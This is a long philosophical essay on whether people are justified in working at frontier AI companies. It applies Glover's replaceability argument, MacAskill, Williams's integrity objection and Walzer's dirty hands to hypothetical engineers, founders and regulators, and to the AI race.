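The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but correctly says that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover thought anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences would find this argument hard to refute. He also noted that it would excuse a great deal, including running a gas chamber, since someone else can always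 be found to do that.

Glover thought the most promising reply was to count the side effects. A scientist who takes the job gives up the chance to look for more useful research, which the other applicants may not care about. Colleagues who respect his judgment may also start to think better of weapons work. If he refuses on principle, he slightly improves the moral climate of science, and he can campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admitted that these effects won't always settle the matter. A scientist whom nobody listens to, with a large family and no other prospects, might have a decent case for taking the job.

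Petra has other prospects. Coxon's case suggests that obscurity limits a person's influence less than Glover supposed. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes him as one of hundreds like him and not even a major figure among AI safety advocates. His resignation post had more than 115 million views when he spoke to Axios, and within days the leaders of rival companies were agreeing that it was time to slow down. His refusal almost certainly had more effect than the models he would have trained. He was partly lucky, because he spoke when the public was already uneasy and people with an audience amplified him, and the fiftieth person to resign will not get as many views.

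One person's decision to join or leave may still affect what others do. Glover used the term "spirals" for side effects that reinforce themselves. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people sell. When a small party gains a few votes, it looks more electable and gains more. Similarly, each respected researcher who joins a frontier AI company makes joining look more normal to the next one, and each who leaves makes it look less normal.

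### Small shares of a large harm

Petra might fall back on the weaker claim that she makes hardly any difference. Glover thought that the size of a problem often misleads people, because saving one life looks trivial beside a famine but enormous on its own. Similarly, the hundredth of a percentage point that one engineer adds to the risk looks like nothing, though it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths.

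Some contributions to a harm are too small for anyone to notice. Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts about this, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can feel the loss of one bean, so no bandit has noticeably harmed anyone, but the village goes hungry again. Glover concluded that where a harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for their fraction of it, which he called the principle of divisibility. He treated elections differently, because a vote that doesn't change the winner contributes no fraction of a victory.

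AI progress accumulates gradually, but whether a release slips by a month may depend on a threshold. Shelly Kagan (2011) argued that thresholds don't help the excuse much. If a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25, most customers have no effect, but one in 25 triggers the whole order. On average, then, each customer is responsible for one chicken. Likewise, most engineers who turned down a job would delay nothing, but occasionally a refusal would cause a delay. The averaging can go wrong when there is spare capacity, for example when a company has extra engineers to cover the gap.

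Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) goes further by arguing that an act which harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. In his best-known example, a thousand torturers each press a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. The principle also covers the two men who pushed a car off a cliff when either could have done it alone.

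Parfit's principle is hard to apply to Petra because other people are waiting for her job. He took the group that does harm to be the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. If an equally good team would have replaced Petra's the morning after it resigned, resigning would not have prevented the harm, so her team was not such a group. The examples of the beans and the torturers show that small contributions count, but not that replaceable ones do. Whether the principle covers Petra therefore depends largely on whether equally good replacements exist.

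### Where the next applicant comes from

William MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014) gives the standard account of replaceability at work. In his example, Sophie, a graduate, could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned this one down, someone nearly as good would take it and save nine. By taking the job, she therefore saves one extra life a week. MacAskill admitted in a note that real replacements can be considerably more complicated. The complication is that the replacement usually leaves another job, which somebody else then fills. Benjamin Todd called this the Iteration Effect in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012).

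Suppose Petra would produce 100 units of progress a year, on some invented scale, and the next applicant, Bram, would produce 95. If Bram would otherwise be teaching physics, the industry loses 5 units when Petra declines. But suppose he works at a rival company. He leaves a vacancy there, the rival hires someone 95% as good as Bram, and that person may leave a vacancy at a third company. Everyone in the middle of the chain is still building AI, only at a different desk. What the industry loses is the gap between Petra and whoever finally comes in from outside. If *n* posts change hands, the loss is

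100 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

which is 5 for one post, about 23 for five and about 40 for ten. If the last company in the chain can't find anyone, the industry is a whole skilled worker short. It loses up to 100 units, or fewer if the empty post is an unimportant one. When Petra accepts the job, she adds as much as she would have taken away by refusing, even though Bram could have done 95% of the work in front of her.

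An extra engineer also lowers wages a little, which discourages some people from entering the industry and encourages companies to create more posts. Let *S* be the percentage by which the supply of engineers grows when pay rises by 1%, and *D* the percentage by which companies cut posts in response. One more engineer then raises total employment by *D*/(*D* + *S*). If *D* is 1 and *S* is 3, Petra adds a quarter of an engineer to the industry. If *S* is only 0.25, because it takes years to learn the work, she adds four fifths. The excuse assumes that the number of posts is fixed, so that *D* is zero and she adds only the difference in quality. That may be true of a small charity, but it is a strange assumption about companies growing as fast as they can hire.

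So the excuse is strongest for people whose skills are common and weakest for people like Petra. A company that outbids its rivals for her must think either that the next applicant is much worse or that the last 5% is worth a great deal. 80,000 Hours, which had used the argument in its own advice, came to a similar view in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It said that people who suit a job well probably aren't especially replaceable in it, and that anyone who uses replaceability to claim a low impact needs a much more detailed analysis than people usually offer.

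Callum can't take much comfort from this, because replaceability discounts the good in his work as well as the harm. If another safety researcher would have found 95% of the faults he finds, he can claim credit for only the other 5%, plus whatever follows from that researcher, and anyone she displaces in turn, working elsewhere. If she would have come from a university or a government institute, Callum's taking the job leaves her there, where outsiders can benefit from her work.

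### Taking a harmful job to do good

MacAskill argued that it is often better to take a morally controversial but lucrative job and give the money away than to take an innocuous job that pays less. In his example, Sophie might work as an engineer for a petrochemical company. If she causes no more carbon dioxide emissions than the person who would otherwise have had the job, nobody is worse off because she took it, and the people her donations reach are better off. MacAskill thought that the people climate change is set to hurt most would all want her to take the job if we asked them. He ruled out some jobs altogether, including hit man and concentration camp guard.

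The risk of extinction, like the harm from carbon dioxide, falls on everybody, so a different engineer wouldn't endanger different people. Misuse is more like MacAskill's other example, a trader whose speculation in wheat harms the poor. Her replacement would have made other trades and harmed other people, so some of her victims are worse off because of her. MacAskill would still allow her to take the job because she doesn't intend the harm, but if she does as much damage as her replacement would have, the good she does must be much greater than the harm.

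Petra has trouble meeting either condition. She is very good at training models, so she probably adds more risk than her replacement would, and she has no plans to give away her shares. MacAskill's most persuasive case is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories supplying the German army and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. He deliberately ran them less efficiently than someone else would have. Few people at frontier AI companies deliberately work less efficiently than their replacements would, and any who did would presumably lose their jobs.

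A reply to MacAskill on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog raised a different worry, that people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do with their money while sharing responsibility for the harm with everyone else in their industry, so the harm feels lighter than it is. Each person who turned mortgages into securities might have had a respectable argument for staying, but the post quotes a Wall Street veteran's estimate that together they would have to give more to charity than they had ever made to undo the damage.

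Petra's argument also has a gap in its last step, where she infers that her work is permissible because it does little harm. Someone who accepts moral constraints would reject that inference, just as they would deny that the surgeon may kill the visitor because a colleague would do it anyway. The notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) add an objection about fairness: Glover assumed that only the effect on others matters, but unfairness can be bad even if it burdens nobody. Petra receives a salary and company shares for taking part in a gamble whose losses would fall on everyone. That seems unfair even if Bram would otherwise have received the salary and shares.

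### Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, where he led research on the risks of AI. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* gives his reasons, and it concedes more than defences of working at an AI company usually do. Carlsmith put the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future at 10% or more. He thought Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important role in that, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He knew of no adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and the best he could offer was getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem for us.

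He also didn't think the benefits of advanced AI justified the gamble. He thought even a selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years while safety research caught up. The only viable kind of justification left for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else might build it otherwise. He noted that this justification has bad versions too, such as simply wanting to be "part of the action".

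Carlsmith still thought that Anthropic did more good than harm in expectation. A company at the frontier can study alarming behaviour in the most capable models and publish what it finds, and its support for regulation is harder to ignore. He felt worse about a world without Anthropic than about the present one. But he admitted that this comparison might be misleading, because without Anthropic its staff would be doing something else, and the company may already employ too many of the people who work on AI safety. He was also wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing even though it would cripple its business.

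He didn't base his decision on this verdict, because he thought it could be right to work even for an institution that does more harm than good. A new employee usually strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so working at a harmful one is normally harmful. But one person's work can have the opposite effect, as Callum's might if his findings delay releases more than his repairs speed them up.

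Even if such work has good consequences, it may still be impermissible, because good consequences don't license breaching a constraint. Carlsmith mostly left this question open. He relied on a "reasonably strong intuition" that some people he knew at AI companies were right to be there, such as Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. This is weak support, because an intuition about people one admires and is about to join is especially hard to trust. Carlsmith himself said that the intuition counted only if it was reliable.

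A reader commented that the post looked like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith would do more good by working for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith weighed the objections differently. Carlsmith had discussed efforts to restrain AI development and supported them, but he thought that a pause is mainly useful for buying time for safety research, and that people inside companies can help to bring one about. His own choice depends most on how much he would achieve at Anthropic compared with elsewhere, and he declined to explain his thinking on that. That is understandable, but it means readers can judge only his case for Anthropic, not his case for going there.

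### What if everyone reasoned this way?

Glover thought little of the obvious retort to the weapons scientist, "What if everyone did that?" The philosopher David Lyons had argued that the question changes nothing once the act is fully described. Here the full description is taking a weapons job that someone equally qualified would otherwise take, and if every biologist did that, there would be about as many weapons as before. If we leave out what other people will do, we may get terrible advice, such as that one state should disarm while its enemies keep their missiles.

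Carlsmith considered a newer version from decision theory. If other people reason much as I do, my choice is connected with theirs, so I should choose as I would want all of us to choose. The AI race looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. On this reasoning, perhaps Anthropic should hold back, since it would want every company to do so. Carlsmith replied that some current and potential competitors profess beliefs and intentions which suggest they would race regardless. They don't reason as Anthropic does, so they would not match its restraint.

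This seems right about competitors of that kind, but the argument still applies among the companies that do reason alike. One reckless competitor justifies racing only if it could build something dangerous nearly as soon without the others. A company well behind the leaders might take much longer if the leaders stopped giving it results to copy.

A company that cares only about safety isn't really in a prisoner's dilemma anyway, because it would gladly hold back if its rival did. Suppose the chances of catastrophe were as follows (the figures are invented):

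| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Careful company races | 10% | 6% |
| Careful company holds back | 12% | 2% |

If *p* is the probability that the rival races, the risk is 6 + 4*p* per cent when the careful company races and 2 + 10*p* per cent when it holds back. Racing is safer only if *p* is greater than two thirds. A rival facing the same figures can make the same calculation. If each is 90% sure that the other will race, both will race, and everyone will face a 10% risk, even though both companies would prefer the 2% risk they would face if both held back.

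### Accepting the race

Coxon thinks that companies overestimate *p*, though he doesn't put it that way. He told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and about China, and that this paranoia can help to justify pushing ahead. In his resignation post, quoted in Outlook Business, he called accepting the race "a hubristic gamble". Accepting the race also changes it, because each time Anthropic trains a stronger model because OpenAI is about to, OpenAI has a better reason to hurry. The careful company therefore helps to determine its rival's choice, which the table treats as something the company can only estimate.

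Events before and after his resignation give some support to both Coxon and Carlsmith. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In late November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures showing how its models had improved at predicting text in pretraining, and asked other companies to do the same so that the figures could be used to pace development. Sharing them would leave rivals less need to guess how fast the others are going. On the other side, Axios described the companies in September as going full speed ahead while practically begging for regulation. The Hindustan Times reported that China dismissed the American executives' fears as "fearmongering".

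Coxon was hopeful about an agreement among American companies, because incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had made one more feasible. CTech also reported that he did not think the world was on course to prevent a global race, and that he said preventing one might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. So Carlsmith's claim that some rivals would race regardless looks weaker for Anthropic's nearest competitors than when he made it, but still plausible for some competitors abroad. Executives' statements are weak evidence, however, because a company can endorse a slowdown without slowing down.

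Every competitor can also cast itself as the careful company. OpenAI's founders worried about Google's lead in AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Both groups may have been right about the company they distrusted, but each added another competitor. The notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) describe a related worry that Glover discussed. If people generally believed that harmless-seeming acts were permissible, they would use that belief to rationalise terrible behaviour, so perhaps those who know the argument is sometimes sound should keep it to themselves. It is far too late for that in AI, because the people with most to gain from the argument already know it well.

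Anyone who sincerely relies on this argument takes on some obligations. If the only thing that justifies a company in building superintelligence is that others will, then it should want the others to stop, help to make that possible, and say what would make it stop too. Carlsmith accepted much of this. He thought that Anthropic should be ready to support the right kind of global restraint, and that a time might come when it should drop out of the race alone. He wished he were more confident that it would. A reader asked him what conditions would make dropping out a good idea, and the same question applies to every company in the race. A company that won't answer it looks to its rivals like one that would keep building regardless, which gives them the same reason to continue.

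## Integrity and dirty hands: when a justified choice still has a moral cost

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man for whom the replaceability argument works almost perfectly. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The older man replies that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and would probably advance the research faster. George can therefore argue that he would slow the research by taking the job, whereas Glover's weapons scientist could argue only that he made no difference.

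Williams describes George in his half of *Utilitarianism* (1973), where he attacks the theory that his co-author, J. J. C. Smart, defends. Utilitarians judge an act by its effects on everyone's welfare, so they would tell George to take the job. Williams thought they would also consider this answer obvious, and he disagreed that it was.

His other character, Jim, is on a botanical expedition in South America when he comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty Indians, picked at random, to discourage protests against the government. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of killing one of them himself. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. The prisoners are begging him to accept.

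### Commitments and calculations

Utilitarians hold people just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, a doctrine Williams called "negative responsibility". If Jim refuses, the relatives of the dead can truthfully tell him that he could have prevented the deaths, and Williams accepted that Jim would be responsible in some sense. But he denied that Jim would have made the deaths happen. Pedro would do the shooting, for purposes that are not Jim's, and a captain who told Jim "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying. A utilitarian treats Pedro's plans as one more fact about the situation, so those plans determine what Jim must do. A founder who builds dangerous AI because his rivals would otherwise build it lets them decide for him in much the same way.

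Williams's main argument starts from the idea that people mostly get happiness from caring about things other than happiness, such as a person, a cause, an institution or a career. Some of these are tastes that they can drop easily. Others are what Williams called commitments, which a person may have built his life around. George's opposition to chemical weapons could be such a commitment. A utilitarian would have him count it as one satisfaction among many and give it up if the total went against it. In his case, the total goes against it only because a more zealous chemist happens to want the same job.

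Williams thought it absurd to demand this. Someone who complied would become a channel between everyone's desires and the best decision, and his decisions would no longer come from anything he cared about. This is what Williams meant by saying that utilitarianism attacks a person's integrity.

Williams wrote that these considerations do not by themselves settle what George or Jim should do, though people often suppose his argument proves more. He also thought the utilitarian answer is wrong for George and probably right for Jim, but those are further judgments, and he gave little argument for them. He argued that George should decide by trying to understand his own reluctance, without discounting it or simply adding it to the utilitarian total. George might do this and still conclude that his children need him to take the job.

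Williams suggested reasons why the two cases might differ. Jim's objection to killing people may largely be an objection to their being killed, in which case shooting one man serves it better than refusing does. It may also matter that the people Jim can save are real and in front of him, while George would be protecting people who are hypothetical, in the future, or somewhere else. Founders of AI companies often talk as if they were Jim, but the people they hope to save are mostly like the ones George would be protecting, and nobody has begged the founders to accept, as the villagers beg Jim.

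### Is George's distress already in the sum?

Utilitarians can quickly reply that their view accounts for George's feelings. If the job would make him miserable, his misery counts against taking it, but he should still take it if that is the best choice overall.

Williams thought that George's misery would hardly ever change the utilitarian answer, because it is only one man's unhappiness. A consistent utilitarian should arguably give it no weight at all. If taking the job is best before anyone counts George's feelings, then by utilitarian standards his guilt rests on a mistake, and utilitarians have good reason to ignore such feelings. Otherwise, if a majority were upset enough by the sight of a harmless minority, their distress could justify removing it.

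More importantly, the reply misdescribes what George feels. His reluctance expresses his belief that the work is wrong, unlike a toothache, which he might put up with for his family's sake. Someone who calls him squeamish tells him nothing about whether that belief is true, and only invites him to look at it from the outside, as a symptom.

A utilitarian can give a better answer than the one about distress. She can say that her theory is a standard for which acts are right, not a guide to how to think, and that the world may well go better if it contains people who won't work on nerve gas even when the expected consequences favor it. Then she has to admit that George may do the wrong thing by refusing, and that she is glad he is the sort of man who would refuse. Williams thought this was a serious problem for the theory. The position is uncomfortable, but people make similar judgments about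 a soldier who disobeys an order out of mercy.

Others don't accept that it is absurd for utilitarianism to demand that people give up their own projects. In *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, Venkatesh defends utilitarianism against the integrity objection. One reason to defend it is that people depend on one another so heavily that anyone's project may turn out to cause other people's deaths. It seems reasonable to expect someone to drop a project then, however committed he is to it.

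That matters for Petra, because integrity is not always a reason to refuse. Suppose she has wanted to build a thinking machine since she was twelve. Her commitment is then as deep as George's, and Williams's own list of things people can be committed to includes "one's own genius" and "the pursuit of danger". If the calculation favoured stopping, she could make the same complaint as George. So enthusiasts can appeal to integrity as well as objectors, and the appeal does not settle what either owes to strangers. Williams remarked that the prisoners in the square quite properly take no interest in Jim's integrity, and people exposed to a dangerous model have no more reason to take an interest in Petra's.

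### The charge of self-indulgence

If refusing makes things worse, a person who refuses seems to be keeping his own hands clean while others bear the harm. Glover called this "a possessive attitude" to one's own virtue. Williams answered the charge in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1976), by asking what sort of motive the accused person is supposed to have.

Williams answered that a self-indulgent person has turned his attention from other people to himself. While a generous man thinks about somebody who needs help, a self-indulgent one thinks about his own generosity and enjoys the thought of displaying it. Williams contrasted a man who acts out of great love for Isolde with one who is concerned for his image of himself as a great Tristan. If George refuses because of what nerve gas does to people, he isn't self-indulgent, even if his refusal turns out badly.

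Utilitarians can be self-indulgent too. Williams imagined someone who abandons a dependent for the sake of the general good but cares mostly about being a benefactor of mankind. The charge of self-indulgence may therefore fit some founders better than it fits the people who resign. A founder who believes that humanity needs a careful company at the front, and that he is the one to run it, could easily be acting out of self-regard. He can check by imagining that another company did the careful work just as well and got the credit. If that would disappoint him, his concern is at least partly for himself.

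Someone might say that others may build dangerous AI, but "not through me". Williams thought that these words don't express any particular motive. One person might say them out of fear of contamination, another out of pride, and a third because he has a settled objection to the work that other people's behaviour won't change. It helps to look at what the person gives up by refusing, because someone who gives up a lot can still be admiring himself, but is less likely to be. Coxon does fairly well by this test, since he left Anthropic before he owned any of its shares.

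Williams also doubted that integrity is a virtue, because it supplies no motive of its own. A person with integrity acts from the things he cares about most, and if he starts acting for the sake of his integrity, he is thinking about himself instead. So Callum has a good reason to leave his company if its model will help people make pathogens, but wanting to keep his integrity is a poor reason.

All of this assumes what Williams called a reliable choice, where it is certain beyond reasonable doubt that refusing will lead to the worse outcome. He called it "a cop-out" to escape every such case by doubting the threat, but he accepted that the more horrible an act is, the more probable its good result has to be. Jim has the captain's word and can see the rifles, while a founder has only a forecast of what his competitors will do over several years, so the founder can doubt the threat without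 evading the choice.

### The politician who orders torture

People have dirty hands when they do what is justified on the whole and yet do wrong by doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* traces the idea to Machiavelli but credits its current prominence to the American political theorist Michael Walzer, who adapted the name from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. Bernard Williams treated it as a separate problem from that of George, the chemist in his example who is offered a job in weapons research. Politicians act for people who expect results from them, often in places where few moral rules apply, so one can ask whether they should give much weight to private conscience at all.

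Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. He goes to the colony's capital to negotiate while a terrorist campaign is under way there. His side has captured a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where to find several bombs hidden in apartment buildings and due to explode within a day. The politician orders the man tortured, even though he believes torture is always wrong and said so often and angrily when he was running for office.

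Walzer thinks the politician does the right thing but is still guilty of a moral crime, so sadness would not be enough. Augustine described a soldier who is melancholy about killing in a just war, but Augustine did not think the soldier was doing wrong. The politician believes that he himself is doing wrong, and Walzer agrees with him because overriding a moral rule doesn't cancel it, so the politician has still broken it.

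Walzer finds support in the way people defend themselves. People who justify an act deny that they were at fault, while people who offer an excuse admit it, and those who have broken a serious rule often do both at once. Hamlet, who has been savage to his mother, says "I must be cruel only to be kind." He justifies himself by claiming a good purpose, but he also admits to cruelty and offers the excuse that he had no choice.

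Some utilitarians think that guilt is merely useful, because people who would feel guilty about breaking good rules won't break them lightly. Walzer replies that if a politician who broke such a rule came to believe that he had done nothing wrong and that his guilt was just a helpful habit, he would have no reason to go on feeling guilty.

A trick can also remove feelings of guilt when no belief supports them. Some members of a firing squad may get blanks, so that no one can be sure he fired a fatal shot. If the execution is just, Walzer sees nothing wrong with comforting the men this way. But suppose one of them thinks the prisoner is innocent and takes part for some overriding reason. If the chance that he fired a blank comforts him, he can't have held that belief very seriously. Working at a large AI company provides the same comfort, though no one planned it, because no engineer can be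 sure that her own work produced the dangerous capability. If Petra finds this a relief, she should ask how seriously she takes her 5%.

### Is there anything left to be guilty of?

In *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands*, Nielsen (2007) denies that a justified act leaves any guilt behind. If torture really was the least bad option, the politician did what he ought to have done, and so did no wrong. A decent man would feel dreadful afterwards and might well feel guilty, but that feeling would not make him guilty.

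Nielsen's view has the advantage of never requiring anyone to do wrong, but it has more trouble accounting for the victim's complaint. Whatever the prisoner had done, he did not deserve torture, and it would be strange to tell him that he has no complaint because more people were at risk. Walzer mentions Robert Nozick's suggestion that breaking a rule for good reasons may leave a duty to make reparations. Nielsen could accept that duty and still deny the guilt, and then the two sides would differ mainly about what to call it. The duty matters more in practice, because a politician who thinks he owes the victim nothing won't make reparations.

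A founder may owe a debt of this kind even if his company is more careful than its rivals and the people exposed to his models are no worse off than they would otherwise have been. The man Jim shoots would also have died anyway, but Jim has still killed him. If Jim owes something to the man's family, the founder isn't freed from owing something too just because he left people no worse off. His position may be worse than Jim's, because the prisoners asked Jim to shoot.

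### Glory, suffering and punishment

Walzer describes three ways of thinking about a politician with dirty hands. One is Machiavelli's, in which a good man who wants to found or reform a republic has to learn "how not to be good", as Romulus did when he murdered his brother. If he succeeds, he gets power and glory. His crimes are still crimes, but people decide the results were worth them, or forget them. Machiavelli doesn't say how such a man should feel about what he has done.

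If AI cures most diseases, few people are likely to ask what risk of disaster its builders accepted on everyone's behalf. Some builders may be counting on that and expecting to be judged kindly later. Walzer thinks the victims of a crime may be able to absolve the person who committed it, but that history can't. Good outcomes usually have many causes, including luck, and the worst outcomes of AI would leave nobody alive to judge the builders.

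Max Weber's politician is a tragic hero who does bad things to do good, knows that he loses his soul by it, and suffers ever after. Walzer admires his self-knowledge but distrusts his suffering. We can't know what such a man loses by doing his duty, because "he himself fixes the price he pays". Some men like him are hypocrites or enjoy the pain.

The third model comes from Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, about terrorists in tsarist Russia who kill for their cause and are ready to be executed for it. Their deaths atone for what they did. Walzer doesn't want anyone executed, but he finds this model the most attractive because working out a fitting penalty forces people to look closely at the crime. He compares it to civil disobedience, in which people break a law for moral reasons and accept the punishment. But nobody has the job of punishing a politician who has broken a moral rule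 for reasons of state. Walzer concludes that the rest of us have to punish him, and that we will probably get our own hands dirty in doing so.

### Acting in other people's name

Citizens may have dirty hands too. Dennis Thompson, in *Political Ethics and Public Office* (1987), objected to blaming either isolated leaders or impersonal organisations for what governments do. In a democracy, officials act for citizens and with them, so citizens who authorise a dirty policy share dirty hands with the person who carries it out. Nick (2019) similarly argues that many of the officials and other politicians around a leader get their hands dirty.

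How much responsibility the public shares for such a choice depends on what people knew and agreed to. *Dirty Hands and the Complicity of the Democratic Public* treats secrecy and authorisation as separate questions, which helps with Walzer's case. The voters who elected a man because he condemned torture did not authorise him to order it. If they find out and re-elect him, they come much closer to sharing responsibility for it. Likewise, if Denise approves a model under a law that voters supported knowing the risks, they share responsibility for her decision, but they share very little of it if her superiors have kept the worst test results secret.

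A founder can't share the guilt with others in this way. Walzer says we resent politicians partly because they claim to act on our behalf and take risks for our greater good that endanger us. Founders of AI companies do both, but nobody elected them, and most of the people exposed to the risk can't remove them. The excuse of dirty hands fits founders less naturally than it fits people whose office requires them to act, because founders gave themselves the job.

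Walzer's politicians also chose to be where they are, and he thinks the rest of us probably have a right to avoid positions in which we might have to do terrible things. Nick argues that once people face a dirty-hands conflict, they can no longer keep their hands clean. If she is right, a founder's most important decision may have been to start the company. By the time he is choosing between releasing a risky model and losing ground to a reckless rival, both options may well be wrong. He can't fully excuse either by saying he had no good alternative, because he helped put himself in that position.

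### What a wiser civilisation would do

A founder might build superintelligence while saying that a wiser world would not. Anthropic makes a milder statement of this kind in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values it wants its model Claude to have. In a passage on Claude's wellbeing, Anthropic writes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing advanced AI quite differently, with more caution and less commercial pressure. It describes its strategy as a bet that taking part is better than abstaining. It says that competition, lack of time and immature science limit how well it can do right by Claude and the rest of the world, and adds, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless."

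Anthropic says that a wiser civilisation would do this differently, but not that it wouldn't do it at all. The imaginary founder goes further and says he would rather nobody built superintelligence, but he is building it because others will. Jim is in the same position, and he may well be right to shoot. But Jim would be overjoyed if the captain changed his mind and sent everyone home. If an enforceable treaty stopped all work on superintelligence and the founder felt cheated of his life's work instead of relieved, then his rivals were not his only reason for building it, and perhaps not his main one.

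Anthropic's passage contains both halves of Hamlet's defence. The bet is a justification, and the remarks about competition and time are something like an excuse. It is less clear what fault the company is admitting. Anthropic does apologise to Claude, if Claude's interests count morally, for any costs to it that the company is "contributing unnecessarily to". This leaves out the case that interested Walzer, in which a person is guilty of a wrong that was necessary. An apology for unnecessary costs is also consistent with Nielsen's view. In the passage, Anthropic accepts responsibility towards the people exposed to the risk but does not apologise to them.

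In Anthropic's defence, the document is written largely for Claude, so it makes sense that the apology is addressed to Claude. Few companies publicly admit that their whole industry works under bad conditions, and a hostile lawyer could use the admission against Anthropic. The statement therefore carries some risk, but not much for a company of Anthropic's size.

### What would show that someone means it

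In "Spain", his poem about the Spanish Civil War, W. H. Auden wrote of "the conscious acceptance of guilt in the necessary murder". George Orwell complained that only a man to whom murder was at most a word could have written that, and Auden later changed the line. Guilt is easy to accept in general terms, but real acceptance would at least name the wrong and the people wronged, as in "We are exposing you to this risk, we did not ask you, and we think the risk is about this large."

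Walzer's complaint about the suffering servant suggests a second test, which is whether someone else decides the consequences of a person's guilt. Suppose the founder of Petra's company says in an interview that he loses sleep over the danger. He may well be telling the truth, but he has decided the consequences for himself. Suppose instead that he supports a law making his company pay for any serious harm its models do, whether or not anyone can prove negligence, with a court deciding the amount. He would then have given up control of the consequences. A company that accepts full responsibility but decides which evidence outsiders may see has kept that control. Casar made a similar complaint about the logs that Anthropic withheld.

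Compensation after a catastrophe can't cover the worst cases. If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion and gave all of it away as compensation, each of the world's eight billion people would get $250. After human extinction, there would be nobody to pay. Anyone who takes the obligation to compensate seriously therefore has to meet much of it before any harm occurs, by giving up revenue, time or control.

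A founder could object that every such sacrifice weakens the careful company and helps a careless one. He may be sincere, and he may be right about some sacrifices. But he could use the same argument to avoid nearly any of them, so outsiders could never tell whether he was sincere. The argument is much weaker when the sacrifice is his own and not the company's. He could put his own shares into a fund for people the technology harms, run by trustees he doesn't choose, or give an independent body the power to dismiss him. Neither would obviously slow down the next training run. A founder who makes no sacrifice of this kind and becomes rich and famous receives the rewards of Machiavelli's hero, even if he also suffers as Weber's hero does.

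The founder's later decisions are evidence too. Walzer wanted a politician with scruples because he won't override moral rules too quickly or too often. If the founder regrets releasing one model, he should be harder to persuade about the next, and ask for better tests or a longer delay. If he releases the next one just as quickly and publishes the same regrets, the regrets probably aren't affecting his decisions, and he may be getting used to overriding moral rules.

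## What moral corruption is, tested on the makers of nuclear weapons

Moral corruption is hard to detect in yourself, because you need good judgment to tell that your judgment has got worse. A founder who gets used to overriding moral rules may not notice that he is changing. The lasting damage may be to perception, reasoning, motives or conduct, which don't always change together.

Suppose Denise keeps her post for five years and approves thirty models. When the first one arrived without its raw logs, she noticed right away. By the thirtieth, she no longer notices when logs are missing, so her perception has changed. Her reasoning has changed too if she once thought "nothing went wrong last time" was a feeble argument and now finds it a good one. She took the job to protect the public, and her motives have changed if she now mostly wants a quiet month and an offer from one of the companies.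 Her conduct has changed if she signs files she hasn't read.

Another official might read every file carefully long after she has stopped caring what is in it. A third might sign files unread because she is exhausted, and hate herself for it. Outsiders can see changes in conduct most easily, but changes in perception probably do more damage, because people don't argue about a problem they haven't noticed.

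### Habit, thoughtlessness and convenient arguments

Aristotle thought that people acquire a character the way they learn a craft, by practice. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that people become builders by building and brave by doing brave things, and that bad practice makes bad builders. Someone might become a coward through many cowardly acts, but not through a single one. Aristotle also thought the process was hard to reverse. Someone who has made himself unjust can't become just merely by wishing to, in the same way that a man who has thrown a stone can't call it back, though he could have kept hold of it.

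Aristotle also distinguished weakness from vice. A weak-willed person knows he is acting badly and regrets it, while a vicious person believes he is acting well and so doesn't notice his vice. If that is right, Petra should worry more if her doubts fade without good reason than while they still trouble her. But it is not obvious what bad habit she is practising. Training models mostly exercises patience, care and teamwork, which are virtues. If the work corrupts her, the harmful habit is probably smaller, such as changing the subject whenever a friend asks about the risk.

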